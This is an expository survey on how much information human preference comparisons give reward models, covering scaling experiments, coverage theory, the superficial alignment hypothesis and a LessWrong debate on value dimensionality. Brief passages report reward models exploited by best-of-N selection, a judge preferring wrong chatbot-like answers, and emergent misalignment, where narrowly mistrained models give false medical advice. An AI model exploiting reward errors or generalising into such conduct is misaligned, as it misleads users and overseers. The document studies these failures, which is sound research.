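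The constant γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a large gap set by the assumed limits on the features and weights. At a gap of 4, γ is 0.018 and 1/γ² is about 3,200. The theorem covers the worst case, in which every pair is about as uninformative as one with that gap, so its error bound is far too high for typical data. With the average p(1 − p) of 0.15 instead, the average squared error is about 6.6 × d/n. For 50,000 labels, the typical error in a predicted gap is 0.04 with 10 features, 0.11 with 100 and 0.36 with 1,000. All three are small compared with gaps that have a standard deviation of 2.

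This applies only to pairs like those in the dataset. Training a language model on the reward pushes it toward the highest-scoring responses, which may be unlike any the annotators compared.

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when one kind of response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. Maximum likelihood then gives that response the highest score the limits on the weights allow, because no other comparison counts against it, and adding comparisons among the other responses doesn't correct the error.

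Their remedy is to be pessimistic about what the data don't cover. The method considers all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the labels, evaluates each way of responding by the least favourable of them, and picks the one that does best on this test. In the four-response example, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the loss is at most about

√(d/n) × (a coverage term),

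apart from constants. The coverage term is small if the dataset has many pairs that vary in the features of the best responses and large if it has few. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when n is large enough, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times this product.

Coverage concerns only differences between responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses to one prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, but coverage is still adequate because only the second feature matters for choosing between them.

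The pessimistic method can't be used directly with a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues argue that common practice has a similar effect. InstructGPT's training penalises the language model for moving too far from where it started, which keeps it near responses that the comparisons cover.

Poor coverage may barely reduce the total number of bits. Suppose that one of 100 features is whether an answer warns about a dangerous drug interaction, and that no pair in the dataset differs in it. The limit for 50,000 labels falls by less than 1%, from 520 to 516 bits, even though the labels provide no information about how much such a warning matters.

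If one pair in 1,000 differs in this feature by 2 units, only 50 labels provide information about its weight. Even if the reader knew all the other weights, the standard error of this weight would be about 0.18, compared with 0.06 under even coverage. Real datasets are uneven in this way. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 1.9% asked it to extract information from a passage. If the same proportion held for all 33,000 prompts, only about 600 would ask for extraction.

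More comparisons of the same kind would fix this slowly, since 98% of them would be about something else. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team did something similar by targeting its reward model's mistakes. It fetched up to 8 similar pairs to label for each human-checked pair the model got wrong, but only 1 for each pair the model got right with 90% confidence. This works only for weaknesses that show up in the human-checked pairs, so it wouldn't add a feature that those pairs lack.

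## What do experiments show when the number of comparisons grows?

More comparisons usually make a reward model better, but each tenfold increase tends to help less than the one before, and some abilities don't improve at all. Aouad and colleagues measured this most cleanly by replacing human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which gave them as many labels as they wanted and a "true" reward for every response.

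They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, generated 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. In each pair, they labeled the response that the large model scored higher as preferred. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 comparisons (from two prompts) and 300,000 (from all 1,000).

To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and checked how the large model scored the picks. A larger N helps at first. Beyond some point, it mostly finds responses that the small model overrates. Aouad and colleagues therefore took the N with the highest average true reward and compared that reward with the average for an unselected response. They fitted four curves to the resulting gains, where M is the number of comparisons:

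| Shape of the curve | R² for the 0.6-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

(An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.) √log M also fitted best for the larger models, with 0.989 and 0.972.

Another set of runs used labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. √log M still fitted well, with an R² of 0.951 for the smallest model and 0.963 for the middle one. The largest model had no noisy run. If the reward gaps were normally distributed, two annotators this noisy would agree only about 58% of the time, and each label would carry about 0.12 bits. The simulated labels were therefore probably noisier than most human labels.

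√log M and log M fit the data almost equally well because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better. If both curves passed through the same end points, increasing M to 30 million would add 59% of the rise over that range under √log M and 74% under log M. But the gain clearly doesn't grow in proportion to M or even √M.

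Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used the same kind of setup in 2023. They found that as the language model moves away from its starting point, true reward first rises with the square root of the distance, then falls. They also varied the number of comparisons, but found no equally simple law for its effect.

### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple theory. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The gain over an average response is then at most

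σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, that the trained language model is allowed to have from the starting model. For best-of-N selection, K is about ln N − 1. The quantity p is the probability that a given response is a suitable answer to the prompt.

The data term follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others, so the expected reward of those others stays average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even someone who knew their rewards perfectly could only choose the best of them, or an average response if they are all below average.

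Call the expected gain from this choice G. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so for any t > 0,

e^(tG) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives G ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing the right side over t gives the ceiling. The K term comes from the same calculation with K in place of ln(1 + 2pM).

With p = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the data term is √(2 × 9.90) = 4.45 standard deviations. With 100,000, it is √(2 × 12.21) = 4.94, or 11% higher. Another tenfold increase in comparisons adds 9%. Raising K much beyond ln(pM) can't raise this limit, so it only adds opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors.

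A well-chosen dataset gets fairly close to this ceiling. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons can cover every possible pair of 447 responses. The logarithm of 447 is half that of 200,000, so for large datasets the loss is at most a factor of about √2. Noise doesn't change the form of the law because each response takes part in 446 comparisons, and its win rate averages out most of the noise.

### Diminishing returns without a simple reward

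The theory assumes a reward with no structure, where every response has its own random number and there is no pattern to learn. Returns still diminish, because the best of 200,000 random draws isn't much better than the best of 20,000. The flattening curve therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward is simple enough for a few thousand labels to cover most of it.

A reward with only a few features would also produce diminishing returns, because new labels would soon repeat information from earlier ones. So we can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether the reward is very simple or extremely complicated.

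The theory also can't describe the experiment exactly, because none of the test responses appeared in any comparison. With p at 0, the predicted ceiling on gains would also be 0. But the reward models improved on the new prompts, so they must have learned patterns that the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data generalise between prompts, and they fit the curve's height and steepness freely, so the good fit supports the shape of the law more than the explanation for it.

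They also leave a test with human preferences to future work. In four prompts they examined, even the large model's scores weren't quite normally distributed. Because they added comparisons by adding prompts, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of more varied prompts.

### When a smaller dataset wins

Results on public preference datasets are less consistent. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different amounts of data from four such datasets. On held-out labels from the same dataset, doubling the data helped most for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with an average gain of 2.4–4.7%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000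 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Earlier results also conflicted. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite a summarisation project in which each doubling of the number of comparisons added 1.1% accuracy, up to about 65,000 comparisons. They also cite the Llama 2 project, in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

Noise tolerance is another proposed way to compare datasets. In experiments that reversed 30% of the labels, accuracy stayed between 79% and 95% of its peak, depending on the dataset and the model. This loss is small considering how much information the reversals destroy. If a response wins with probability p, randomly reversing 30% of the labels multiplies 2p − 1 by 0.4. For a reader who initially has no idea which response is better, each label then carries only 12–16% of its original information.

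That is roughly equivalent to halving the dataset three times. At 2.4–4.7% per halving, the expected loss in accuracy for SafeRLHF is about 7–14%, and the measured loss was 6–15%. So tolerance of noise and weak returns to more data may be largely the same effect. Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Shen, Sharma and Qin show that the main effect of the noise was to move the predicted probabilities toward 50%.

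HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of nearly identical responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset that a language model labelled. Training only on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion or more parameters.

### Fifteen million comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided the cost of annotators by using votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers at random and labelled the one with more net votes as better. This produced about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other test sets during training.

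| Ability tested | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Picking the correct answer in coding, maths, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improves throughout |
| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

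More data helped most where there is a right answer. It didn't help predict preferences, which the Bradley-Terry reward is supposed to represent.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model picked the answer with more votes 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training data, accuracy stayed about level when the longer answer had more votes and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data when the shorter one did, so most of the later learning was about exceptions to the rule that longer is better. Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 are sensitive to length and formatting, so a model that relies less on style may predict their choices less accurately.

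Style can't be the whole explanation. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did beat the middle one on Chatbot Arena votes, but more training data still didn't help. Predictions of the expert labels in HelpSteer2, which barely depend on style, didn't improve either. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question.

Noise in the test labels limits how much improvement is possible. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, even someone who knew every choice probability could predict at most 75.5% of the labels. On Chatbot Arena votes, the models in *WorldPM* reached about 63–69%. But this noise doesn't explain why some of the losses rose during training.

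The curves weren't always smooth. In the largest model, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. Someone who had stopped at 10 million would have missed the drop. It happened in a single run and may not recur.

Wang and colleagues also trained on the StackExchange comparisons before training on other datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after training on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 or about 800,000 from RLHFlow, with and without the earlier StackExchange training.

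| Test | 7,000 alone | 7,000 after StackExchange | 800,000 alone | 800,000 after StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.3% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

Adding the 15 million votes to the small dataset raised the programming score by 8 points, but adding them to the large one made almost no difference, so much of their information seems to overlap with the other labels. The larger dataset did 9 points worse on harmlessness. It differs from HelpSteer2 in content as well as size, and the content presumably matters more here.

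The subject of the comparisons made little difference. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's maths board alone. It predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on pairs from the whole network. Votes on maths answers can't contain much information about what people want from a chatbot in general, so training on them may mostly have brought out what the model had already learned about answer quality.

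### How many features do the labels express?

If a few features accounted for most labels, that could help explain the weak returns to more data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such features in seven datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable features. They used 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

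A language model then described each feature from pairs where it was strong. In Chatbot Arena, one feature is refusing the user's request, and another is using headings, lists and bold text. Movva and colleagues then predicted the labels from the features and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They published these figures for five of the datasets:

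| Dataset | AUC, 32 features | AUC, reward model | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. Compared with predictions from the full embeddings, which have 1,536 numbers, the 32 features achieve 84% of the gain.

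These percentages are shares of the AUC gain, and the corresponding shares of information are smaller. For a weak predictor, the bits it provides about the label grow with the square of its AUC gain, much as the information in a small reward gap grows with the square of the gap. So 67% of the AUC gain corresponds to roughly 45% of the bits, and the 30% for HH-RLHF corresponds to less than 10% of the bits.

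Movva and colleagues tried allowing up to 128 features per dataset, but the AUC didn't improve. In the Community Alignment dataset, the larger version produced 72 distinct features instead of 24. The data therefore contain many more identifiable differences than the first 32 features cover, but these add little to average accuracy.

Part of what the features miss depends on the prompt. They describe only the responses, so they can't represent a preference for detail in one situation and brevity in another. Adding interactions between prompt and response to the embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, still well below the reward model's 0.789. The features also largely miss correctness, because Movva and colleagues removed maths, coding and other questions with objective answers before the analysis. They note that text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer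 is right.

The number and kind of features also depend partly on how the available responses differ. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses came from one model instructed to produce four answers reflecting diverse values, so that dataset's features are more about content.

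This applies even more to *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), in which Luo, Yang and colleagues took 550,000 pairs, subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and found the directions in which these differences vary most. There were 2,048 or 4,096 directions, depending on the model that supplied the embeddings. The first direction, used alone as a reward, matched or slightly beat a reward trained on the same embeddings. With the smaller model, its accuracy on RewardBench was 73.5%, against 73.3% for the trained reward. Most of the other strong directions were among the first 40, and using more than 100 brought no further benefit.

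However, the calculation hardly uses the labels. If z is the difference between two embeddings, swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes z to −z, but principal component analysis depends on the products z·zᵀ, which stay the same. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. The embeddings also came from models that were already reward models, so their main direction of variation was likely to be close to a reward.

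The labels matter more in the next step, which weights 100 of these directions to suit a particular taste, such as humour or scientific rigour. With the smaller model, five labels for each taste, which carry at most 5 bits, raised average accuracy from 71% to 90%. The same procedure with random directions reached up to 85%. With the larger model, accuracy rose from 84% to 93%, and random directions gave 82% to 88%. A few labels can be very effective when the model already represents the relevant differences and only has to learn which ones matter.

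A small part of a dataset can also have a large effect on one kind of behaviour. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disfavour refusals, even of harmful requests. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 examples in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, without reducing performance on the rest of the benchmark.

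## How much does a pretrained model still have to be told?

Pretraining covers a large share of what people have written about what they like and dislike, so comparisons only have to supply what the model can't already infer about human values. That could take far less information than describing those values from scratch.

Requesting a book from a library works the same way. A novel of 500,000 characters takes 4 million bits to send as plain text. If a library of a million books holds it, a 20-bit shelf number is enough, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A 20-letter title takes 160 bits. A short request can identify a long book, but only if the library holds that book and no other book matches the request.

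### Measuring what is missing

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a measurement. A task, in their definition, is a set of inputs with a probability for each, plus a rule that scores any output. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

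C(T_δ) = min {length of P : score of P ≥ δ}.

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches performance δ on the task T when the program can also use the weights θ of a given pretrained model, which don't count towards its length. The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task at that performance. A program that solves 90% of a set of school maths problems would have to include a good deal of English as well as arithmetic if it started from nothing, but it might need little more than an instruction if it could use a pretrained model.

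No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and measured those. They used three kinds:

- A prompt program puts instructions or worked examples in front of each input and leaves the model's weights alone.
- A data program contains training examples and trains the model on them before it answers anything.
- A parameter program contains the numbers for an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights.

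Prompts and training examples are compressed with the model itself, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, and text the model predicts well takes very few. Adapter parameters take 16 bits each unless the method stores them at lower precision. The script adds 2,080 to 8,376 bits, but the total does not count standard software libraries.

The measured length doesn't include the search for the program. An adapter of a few kilobytes may come from training on the whole dataset, which for mathematics had 395,000 examples. A short program therefore proves that little information is enough to adapt the model, but finding that program may still take many examples.

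### From 500 bytes to 6 gigabytes

The experiments covered three openly released models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and instruction following (IFEval). IFEval takes ordinary requests and adds rules that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas".

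| Task | Pretrained model | Performance reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | 78.4% correct | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Mathematics | SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% correct, its best | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Translation | Olmo3 7B | BLEU score of 34.4, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
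| Instruction following | All three | Their best | About 10–25 million bits (1.3–3.1 megabytes) |

Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. The shortest programs were generally prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, the prompt itself took about 650 bits. At 0.20 to 0.46 bits per label, 1,400 to 3,300 comparisons could carry that much information.

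Raising performance from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program 277 times as long. Conveying that program would take 2.6 million comparisons at 0.46 bits each. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is about as large as the model itself, so the best result for that model came from replacing essentially every weight.

But these lengths are only upper bounds on the bits a task needs. Someone could still find a 100-byte program that does as well as the 151-kilobyte one, so the measurements can show that a task needs few bits but not that it needs many.

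Unlike human values, each of these tasks also has a scoring rule that nobody disputes: the number is right, the translation resembles a reference, or the text contains no commas. Conditional complexity can't be defined without such a rule. For values, the comparisons are supposed to reveal the rule, so nobody can yet run the same measurement on them.

### Pretrained and post-trained models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3 7B solved at most 1.1% of the maths problems, whatever program they tried. After pretraining, it solved 67.6% with the best program, but that program was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long.

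Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant, raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. After post-training, the models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes).

Those models need little additional information because developers already supplied a lot during post-training. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, and the data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for the two tests. A short program for a post-trained model is therefore poor evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

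The same caution applies to an even smaller adaptation. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of random directions in which a model's weights could move and trained only the distance along each. Training 13 of these distances, stored in 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. Those rewards carry at most 90,000 bits, of which the 13 numbers can hold only 208.

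However, this model was already post-trained, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another of their tables, which uses another team's baseline, lists the model at 88.2% on the same test before this training and at 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how the model presents its answers.

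### A thousand demonstrations and a thousand comparisons

With 13 parameters, the model did much worse when Morris and colleagues trained it to imitate written solutions, reaching 83%. With 120 parameters it reached 84%, compared with 95% when trained on rewards. They suggest that imitation needs more capacity because a written solution contains many irrelevant details and doesn't show which ones matter, whereas the little information in a reward is all about success.

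This difference matters for *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known evidence that small datasets suffice. Zhou and colleagues trained a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any comparisons. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate this as the claim that many tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity.

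The 1,000 LIMA examples contain about 750,000 tokens. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, language-model datasets usually take about 1 bit per token to store when compressed with a model. On that estimate, the examples contain about 750,000 bits.

| Dataset | Estimated upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA demonstrations | 750,000 bits (94 kilobytes) |
| 1,000 comparisons, at 63–73% agreement | 200–460 bits (25–58 bytes) |

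The demonstrations could carry 1,600 to 3,800 times as much information as the labels. A label records a choice between two responses, while a 700-token demonstration specifies one response out of all those the model might have written. At 1 bit per token, the probability that the model would have written that exact response is about 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰.

Most of those bits have nothing to do with what people want. In a demonstration that explains how to cook shakshuka, for example, some bits encode whether the peppers come before the onions. As Thinking Machines points out, memorising a dataset takes more bits than a model needs to learn from it to do well on new text. But even if only 1% of LIMA's bits were about what makes a good response, that would be 7,500 bits, at least 16 times as many as 1,000 comparisons carry.

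Only 13 of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious, and Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that refused, wholly or partly, and explained why. The model then answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. But it gave advice on drugging a neighbour's dog, because the request didn't sound openly malicious. The other 987 examples and the pretraining text probably contributed to the model's safe answers too. The hand-written responses averaged 334 tokens, so 13 of them would contain roughly 4,300 bits, while 13 comparisons would carry about 3 to 6 bits.

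The number of examples is a misleading measure of information even when all of them are demonstrations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that their maths training set contains 30 million bits, or about 76 bits for each of its 395,000 examples. The average LIMA example contains ten times as many bits.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model provides no new information about people, and neither do labels produced by a model. Thinking Machines estimates that this kind of training absorbs about 1 bit from each attempt, and a language model may make millions of attempts. Those bits come from the reward model's scores, so counting them as human input would overstate how much people provided.

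### Where more data still helps

In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more data helped. They trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many forum answers and found no improvement in helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objective answers instead and found steady gains. They trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts. Accuracy grew roughly as a fixed power of the number of examples, though this can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%. In mathematics and the multi-fact questions, errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling.

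The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. Both models then answered GSM8K questions, and GPT-4o compared their answers.

| Training data | Correct answers | GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because its answers read like a chatbot's. On the multi-fact questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. Still, the maths judgements are another case of a shared bias. They are nearly unanimous, so each decisive one could carry almost a full bit, but a reward model trained on them would learn to score the less accurate answers higher.

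Vergara-Browne and colleagues see these findings as compatible with short programs, because their definition includes the level of performance. A few hundred bytes can take a model to 72%, but reaching its best performance may take far more. This seems right, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the version many people have in mind. Getting most of the way to a model's best performance might be enough for school maths but not for safety, where the rare failures matter most.

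### Does pretraining pay the cost?

Suppose a full description of human values would take a million bits, but nearly all of it can be deduced from what people have written. The comparisons would then only have to identify that description, as a shelf number identifies a book.

One objection is that the pointer only looks cheap. It is an index into a huge space of possible values, and it is short because something has already narrowed that space. Singling out one candidate takes the same number of bits, whether they come from labels or from text. The accounting by Vergara-Browne and colleagues agrees. They prove that

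C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant,

where K(θ) is the length of the shortest description of the pretrained model itself. If a task is complex and the pointer is short, the missing bits must be in the model, and training had to put them there.

Pretraining text may contain far more information about people's preferences than comparison labels do, and no annotator had to be paid to produce it. Olmo3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage. At about 1 bit per token, that is about 6 trillion bits, compared with at most 23,000 from 50,000 comparisons. If only a millionth of the text's bits were about people's preferences, they would still outnumber the bits in the labels by more than 250 to 1.

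The model can't store all of this. Thinking Machines cites research that found neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would give Olmo3 7B room for 14 billion bits, or 0.25% of its text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. It counts about 3 bits of weights per token, but at 2 usable bits per parameter there would be only 0.2 bits per token. So pretraining supplies more bits than a model can store, and the model keeps those that help it predict text.

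It is harder to say whether those include the right ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, argues that pretraining provides many bits, most of them irrelevant to any given task, while rewards provide far fewer, all of them relevant. The bits from rewards are enough only if pretraining has already brought the model within a few bits of the goal. The post assumes a perfectly specified reward, though, which human comparisons are far from providing.

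The length of the pointer depends on the probability the pretrained model already assigns to the correct reward function. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, an ideal pointer takes 10 bits, which requires at least 22 to 50 comparisons. If it is 1 in 10³⁰, the pointer takes 100 bits, which requires at least 220 to 500. Both numbers of comparisons are tiny compared with the datasets that developers use. If the correct reward function depends on something nobody had written down when the model was trained, its probability may be so low that the pointer is nearly as long as a full description. When Raghavendra and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B direct questions about 100 news events from after its training data ended, it answered only 8% correctly.

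A short pointer can also be impossible to get from comparisons. Suppose a pretrained model has narrowed the possibilities to two, that people want correct answers or that they want answers that look correct, and finds both equally likely. The pointer is then a single bit. But if the annotators never notice the errors in answers that only look correct, both possibilities predict the same labels, and no number of comparisons can provide information about which is true. The bit would have to come from another source, such as an expert who checks the answers.

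## Do small datasets suffice because values are simple or because little signal was available?

Experiments so far suggest that pretrained models fill in much of what the labels leave out, and that popular preference datasets contain little information about contested values. There is less evidence that values themselves are simple. Any of these three explanations would make a small dataset look sufficient, and all three could be true.

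If values have few dimensions, a few thousand comparisons can measure all of them, and further labels mostly repeat what the earlier ones established.

If values are complex but the pretrained model already represents them, the labels only have to pick out which part of its knowledge about people should guide its behavior. That could take very few bits, even if describing the values from scratch would take many.

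If the labels carried little information about human values, the model learned the most common preferences and not much else. This would go unnoticed because the evaluations use similar prompts and annotators, so whatever is missing from the training data is also missing from the tests.

### The argument for few dimensions

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels. The post treats the inconsistency of human values as a good sign, because lossy compression would produce it and compressed values leave less to learn.

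To estimate how much less, the post borrows a result by Abbeel and Ng about learning a reward from expert demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the loss one is willing to tolerate, δ is the chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how many steps ahead matter. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

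| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that we are doomed if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that a bottleneck reduces this number by a factor of about 200. But the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, so it can't show that fewer would fail. By the d/n estimate for comparisons, 50,000 labels would give a typical error of 0.36 in predicted reward gaps, even with 1,000 features. The post claims confidence only in the direction of its argument, not its numbers, and the direction seems right because more features do require more data.

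It also makes a testable prediction. If values have k dimensions, predictions of people's choices should start improving more slowly somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to a constant. For about 10 dimensions, the post's estimate is that this slowdown occurs near 150 comparisons.

That is about right for an ideal learner who knows the features but not their weights. With 10 features and gaps with a standard deviation of 2, it would predict roughly 68% of labels after 15 comparisons and 76% after 150. Noise in the labels would keep it from exceeding 78%, however many comparisons it saw.

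Real reward models have to learn the features as well as their weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. This doesn't refute the prediction, because full performance comes later than the elbow and the network had to learn more than 10 weights.

The post's other evidence is about models more than about people. It cites the principal components found by Luo and colleagues, which hardly depend on the labels, and a finding that four components of a model's internal activity reproduce nearly the full effect of preference training. A small change inside a pretrained model could mean that values are simple, or that pretraining had already encoded them.

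*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) studied preference data directly and found that a small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. It compares this to eigenfaces, a small set of face images that can be combined to approximate most faces. However, variation between people leaves out whatever they share. A model still has to learn that it's wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, even if everyone agrees. Likewise, eigenfaces only describe how faces differ from an average face, which already has two eyes and a nose.

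### Does one direction describe goodness?

A commenter on the LessWrong post cites emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One direction in the model's internal state, or a handful of directions, often controls the whole change. The commenter infers that only a tiny part of the model underlies its understanding of morality, and that the effects of training a model to be good in many respects might spread just as widely.

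Another commenter replies that such a direction isn't a short description of goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number represents elephants only inside a model that already encodes what elephants are.

I think the reply is correct, and the first commenter partly accepts it. The commenter now places the description of goodness in the model's weights, but argues that it still can't be enormous because some of these models have only 8 billion parameters and fit in 8 gigabytes. That limit is very loose, since it is nearly 3 million times the 2.9 kilobytes that 50,000 comparisons can carry. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that the pretrained model already represents values than that values are simple.

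The reply's author also doubts that a narrow genetic channel would make values simple. What a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its innate rewards. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from a reward that recorded only wins, draws and losses, yet its judgements about positions are very complicated.

### Are values easy to learn?

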